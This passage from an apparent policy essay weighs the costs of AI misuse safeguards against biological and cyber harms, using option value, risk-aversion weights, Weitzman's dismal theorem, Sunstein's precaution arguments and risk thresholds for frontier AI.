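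Suppose a biological safeguard costs legitimate users $10 billion a year and prevents 40% of the epidemics a model would otherwise add. The model adds either 0.4 or 0.04 percentage points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. The two are equally likely, and a laboratory trial will show which is right. Keeping the safeguard permanently has an average net benefit of about $9 billion a year. Dropping it if the trial finds the lower risk raises the average to $12.5 billion. The difference is the option value of being able to decide after the trial. A company loses that option once it lets people download the model.

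If both possible risks were ten times smaller, the safeguard would cost more than the losses it prevented in either case, and the option would be worth nothing. The same reasoning applies to hacking, because nobody can recall a model that writes powerful exploits once it has been downloaded. It gives biology more weight only to the extent that the biological estimates are less certain, since a good trial could then change the decision more.

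People can also learn from frequent losses, whereas the first failure to stop a deliberate epidemic could kill millions. This is a good reason for caution about rare disasters, but banks and police have not stopped fraud despite years of practice.

The distinction also depends more on how often the harm occurs than on whether it is biological or cyber. Defenders would have as little practice at handling a $100 billion computer worm as at handling an epidemic. If deliberate epidemics came every ten years instead of every hundred, governments would learn from them, but each one would kill millions of people.

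### Risk aversion over total welfare

People are risk-averse if they prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. Economists usually explain this by assuming that a dollar matters more to someone who has fewer of them. Losing half of one's income is then more than fifty times as bad as losing 1% of it. A common formula for the welfare that people get from a share *c* of their present income is

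U(*c*) = *c*^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α)

where α measures risk aversion. When α is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of *c*.

The table applies this to world income. Each row is a rare loss that averages 0.1% of world income a year, and its weight shows how much worse the loss is than losing exactly 0.1% every year.

| Share of income lost | Yearly chance | Weight if α = 1 | Weight if α = 2 | Weight if α = 3 |
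|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0.11% | 2.6 | 10 | 55 |

An epidemic with 2.5 million deaths belongs near the top of this table. It would kill 0.03% of the world's people, and even ten times as many deaths would be only 0.3%. Righetti's estimate of $1.4 trillion in lost output is a little over 1% of world income. Putting a dollar value on the deaths and treating the whole $23 trillion as lost income raises the loss to about a fifth of the world's total, but the weight at α = 2 is still only about 1.25. Ordinary risk aversion over the world's total welfare therefore gives the central biological estimate almost no extra weight, though it matters a great deal for disasters that threaten half or more of that total.

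People who want a much larger weight should say how large, because the weight alone can determine which harm ranks first. With a 20% rise in cybercrime, neither harm was more than about seven times the other at any of the prices and death estimates in the earlier comparison. A weight of ten would therefore put biology first in every case, while a weight of 1.1 would change the ranking only where the two harms were nearly equal.

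### When the tail dominates

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that the most extreme outcomes could decide the whole analysis. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argues that people have only limited experience from which to estimate how widely outcomes vary, so they must allow for a true spread much wider than it has looked so far. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives extreme outcomes a higher probability than a single best guess would. When he combines this heavy tail with risk aversion, the expected loss of welfare is infinite unless the analyst limits how bad things can get, a result he called the dismal theorem. The answer then depends on that limit, which acts like a value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, and nobody knows what it should be.

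More data does not solve the problem, because most of what people learn from experience is about the middle of a distribution. But the theorem applies only when losses are open-ended. Weitzman considers the tail much less important if a danger can affect only a small part of what people have. That distinction fits cybercrime and biological catastrophe fairly well, since the loss from each fraud is limited, while an epidemic can reach everyone.

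William Nordhaus's *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) shows how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. In its simpler model, the expected loss is finite only if disasters become rarer faster than they become worse. Suppose α is 3, so that each further halving of the world's remaining income is about four times as bad for welfare as the one before. If each halving is also eight times as rare (a tail exponent of 3), it adds half as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total is finite. If each halving is only 2.8 times as rare (an exponent of 1.5), it adds 1.4 times as much, and the total grows without limit.

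Nordhaus then looked at large falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The tail exponent was roughly 4, or about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He calculates that at an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if α were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show. At the lower exponent for the largest falls, the theorem would require less risk aversion, but that estimate rests on thinner evidence. Wars and swings in commodity prices caused many of these falls, so the data are an uncertain guide to the effects of an engineered pathogen.

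Climate research offers mixed evidence for the dismal theorem. *Testing the dismal theorem* examined the tails of climate-damage estimates from three widely used economic models. Estimates from two of the models did not support the theorem, and those from the third supported it only at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future. A wider set of published estimates gave it qualified support. Running the same test on deliberate epidemics would require made-up loss figures.

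Nordhaus also objects to what the theorem would require people to do. If losing everything is infinitely bad, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it will hit. He suggests treating such a loss as extremely but not infinitely bad. The tail can then still matter a lot, as it does for the average death toll of an epidemic, without overriding everything else.

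One of his points is that tail risk should affect a policy only if the policy can change that risk. If only states could make the deadliest pathogens, and their scientists needed no help from a commercial AI model, then safeguards on the model would not change that part of the risk, and its size would not be a reason to make the safeguards stricter.

Weitzman left open how much caution his theorem justifies, and he asked whether taking it literally would "freeze all progress". He listed pandemics and biotechnology among the possible catastrophes but thought climate change was more worrying. His main biological example was genetically modified crops, which he considered fairly safe because evolution has already tried countless combinations of genes. This argument does not apply to an attacker who chooses a pathogen in order to kill.

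### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, defines a catastrophe as a very unlikely event whose harm would be so great and sudden that it seems unconnected to what came before. In a passage that Weitzman quotes, Posner names bioterrorism as a risk whose probability is both low and unknown, and says that this frustrates attempts to respond rationally.

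Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports precautions against worst cases on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes nobody can assign probabilities at all. The first two are reasons to take the average loss seriously, but only the third could justify giving extreme losses more weight than that.

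The strictest form of precaution is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general because it would probably make people worse off, but he finds it attractive in four situations. In two, the worst case is so bad, or so likely, that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might support eliminating it anyway. The other two are when the distribution of outcomes has a heavy tail and when the probabilities are unknown.

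Sunstein returns to unknown probabilities in *‘We simply do not know’*, which discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's defence of maximin. Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, would use the rule only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they give up, and face an outcome they could hardly accept. The threat must also be credible. Biological misuse of AI plausibly meets most of these conditions, but biologists and patients care a great deal about what they might give up. Sunstein adds that the rule is trivial if it applies only when people give up almost nothing by taking precautions. He also notes that two of its defenders' favourite examples, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

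Sunstein suggests a break-even analysis when people can put at least rough limits on a probability. A biological safeguard that costs legitimate users $10 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths by 0.046 percentage points. If today's models add 0.1 to 0.4 points to that chance and the safeguard prevents 40% of the increase, it removes 0.04 to 0.16 points, which is enough to break even over nearly the whole range. If the true risk is ten times higher, the safeguard easily breaks even. If the risk is ten times lower, the safeguard isn't worth its cost unless a life saved from a catastrophe counts for at least three times as much as other lives.

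This kind of test stops working when the probability is tiny and the loss is nearly total. At $8.75 million per death, the death of everyone alive would cost about $72 quadrillion. A yearly chance of one in a million is then an expected loss of $72 billion a year, and a chance of one in ten million is $7 billion, but no evidence could distinguish between those two probabilities. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster's probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 implies an expected loss of about $92 billion a year, and the median specialist's implies more than $9 trillion. Both forecasts cover pathogens engineered with or without AI. Someone who relied on the specialists' number could justify almost any restriction on biology. That is a strong reason to leave such numbers out of the main estimate and first ask whether anyone can describe a credible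 way for extinction to happen.

### The case for giving frequent losses more weight

The same theory of risk aversion can give more weight to cybercrime victims' losses when applied to individuals instead of the whole world. If α is 1, stealing $1,000 from someone who lives on $5,000 a year does about 11 times as much harm as stealing it from someone who lives on $50,000. If α is 2, it does about 120 times as much. These weights are far larger than those for a rare disaster in the first rows of the earlier table.

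How much this changes the comparison depends on who the victims are. If AI defences help small businesses and poorer countries least, a growing share of the losses may fall on them. But the large average loss in complaints to the FBI suggests that many victims had savings to steal. Epidemics also hurt the poor, but an estimate that puts the same dollar value on every death already counts poor victims' lives fully. An estimate in stolen dollars understates the harm to poor victims, because losing the same amount hurts them more.

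Frequent losses are also certain to happen, whereas the biological figure could be badly wrong. Expected harm already allows for doubt about whether an attack will occur, but it does not correct for a biased estimate. A high figure based on judgement is more likely to be an overestimate than an equally high one based on surveys. If the biological estimate is ten times too high, a society that put biological risk first would have neglected $100 billion a year of fraud to prevent $10 billion of expected harm. If it is ten times too low, putting fraud first would have left $1 trillion a year of expected harm unaddressed. Because the second mistake would be so much larger in dollars, doubt by itself is a weak reason to put fraud first.

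Some cyberattacks also do permanent harm, so cyber harm should not all be treated as repairable. Ransomware has probably killed hospital patients, and an attack that cut off power or clean water for weeks could kill many more. At $8.75 million per death, an attack that killed 11,400 people would do as much harm as a year of the fraud in the opening example. Every argument about compensation and recall applies to such an attack. Those arguments support strict safeguards against helping with attacks on hospitals, power grids and water systems, and lighter safeguards for routine security work.

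### Letting estimates inform the rules

A company has to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards even though the arguments are finely balanced and the estimates uncertain. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that it use risk estimates as only part of the basis for this decision. First, the company or a regulator sets a limit on risk, such as the largest acceptable rise in the chance that criminals use a model to do a given amount of damage. Researchers then model how AI abilities could lead to that damage and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company bases its decisions mainly on tests of whether a model has reached it.

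The limit can use the same unit in both fields, which would show whether a company was tolerating ten times as much risk in one as in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable after seeing the result. Koessler and colleagues think companies have tended to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm without asking how likely that harm is, which can make thresholds too strict.

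They stop short of a strict rule because the estimates are so unreliable. Suppose the limit were an extra 0.1 percentage points a year in the chance of an epidemic. The guess for today's models is 0.1 to 0.4 points. If that guess could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.01 to 4 points, well below the limit or far above it. Researchers can much more easily test whether a model raises science graduates' success rate in a laboratory by 10 percentage points.

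Under the proposal, an estimate above the limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. The company could also keep a capability threshold unchanged despite a worrying estimate, if the ability had large benefits or the estimate had serious flaws. That freedom is the proposal's weak point, because a company in a hurry can always find flaws in an estimate. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the figures, or that separate assessors each estimate one step of an attack. They would also prefer regulators to set the limits.

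Anterola and colleagues follow this approach for cyber. Their lowest threshold is a model's first complete success in a simulated network attack, which would remain the threshold even if their dollar estimates changed. This protects it from bad estimates, but also means that better estimates would not change it. A tenfold change in expected harm should at least prompt a review.

This scheme can include extra caution about extreme losses as a margin of safety, which Koessler and colleagues would make larger for graver and less reversible harms. Existing rules show how hard it is to choose a margin. Limits on the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people differ by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries. The Dutch nuclear rule allows a chance of one in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and makes the limit a hundred times stricter for each tenfold rise in deaths. Extended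 to an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths, the rule would allow one such epidemic every six quadrillion years, and nobody could show that any AI model or laboratory meets that standard. A company that wants a margin would do better to pick a modest multiple, such as two or three, publish it separately from the estimate, and apply it to an attack on a water supply as well as to a virus.
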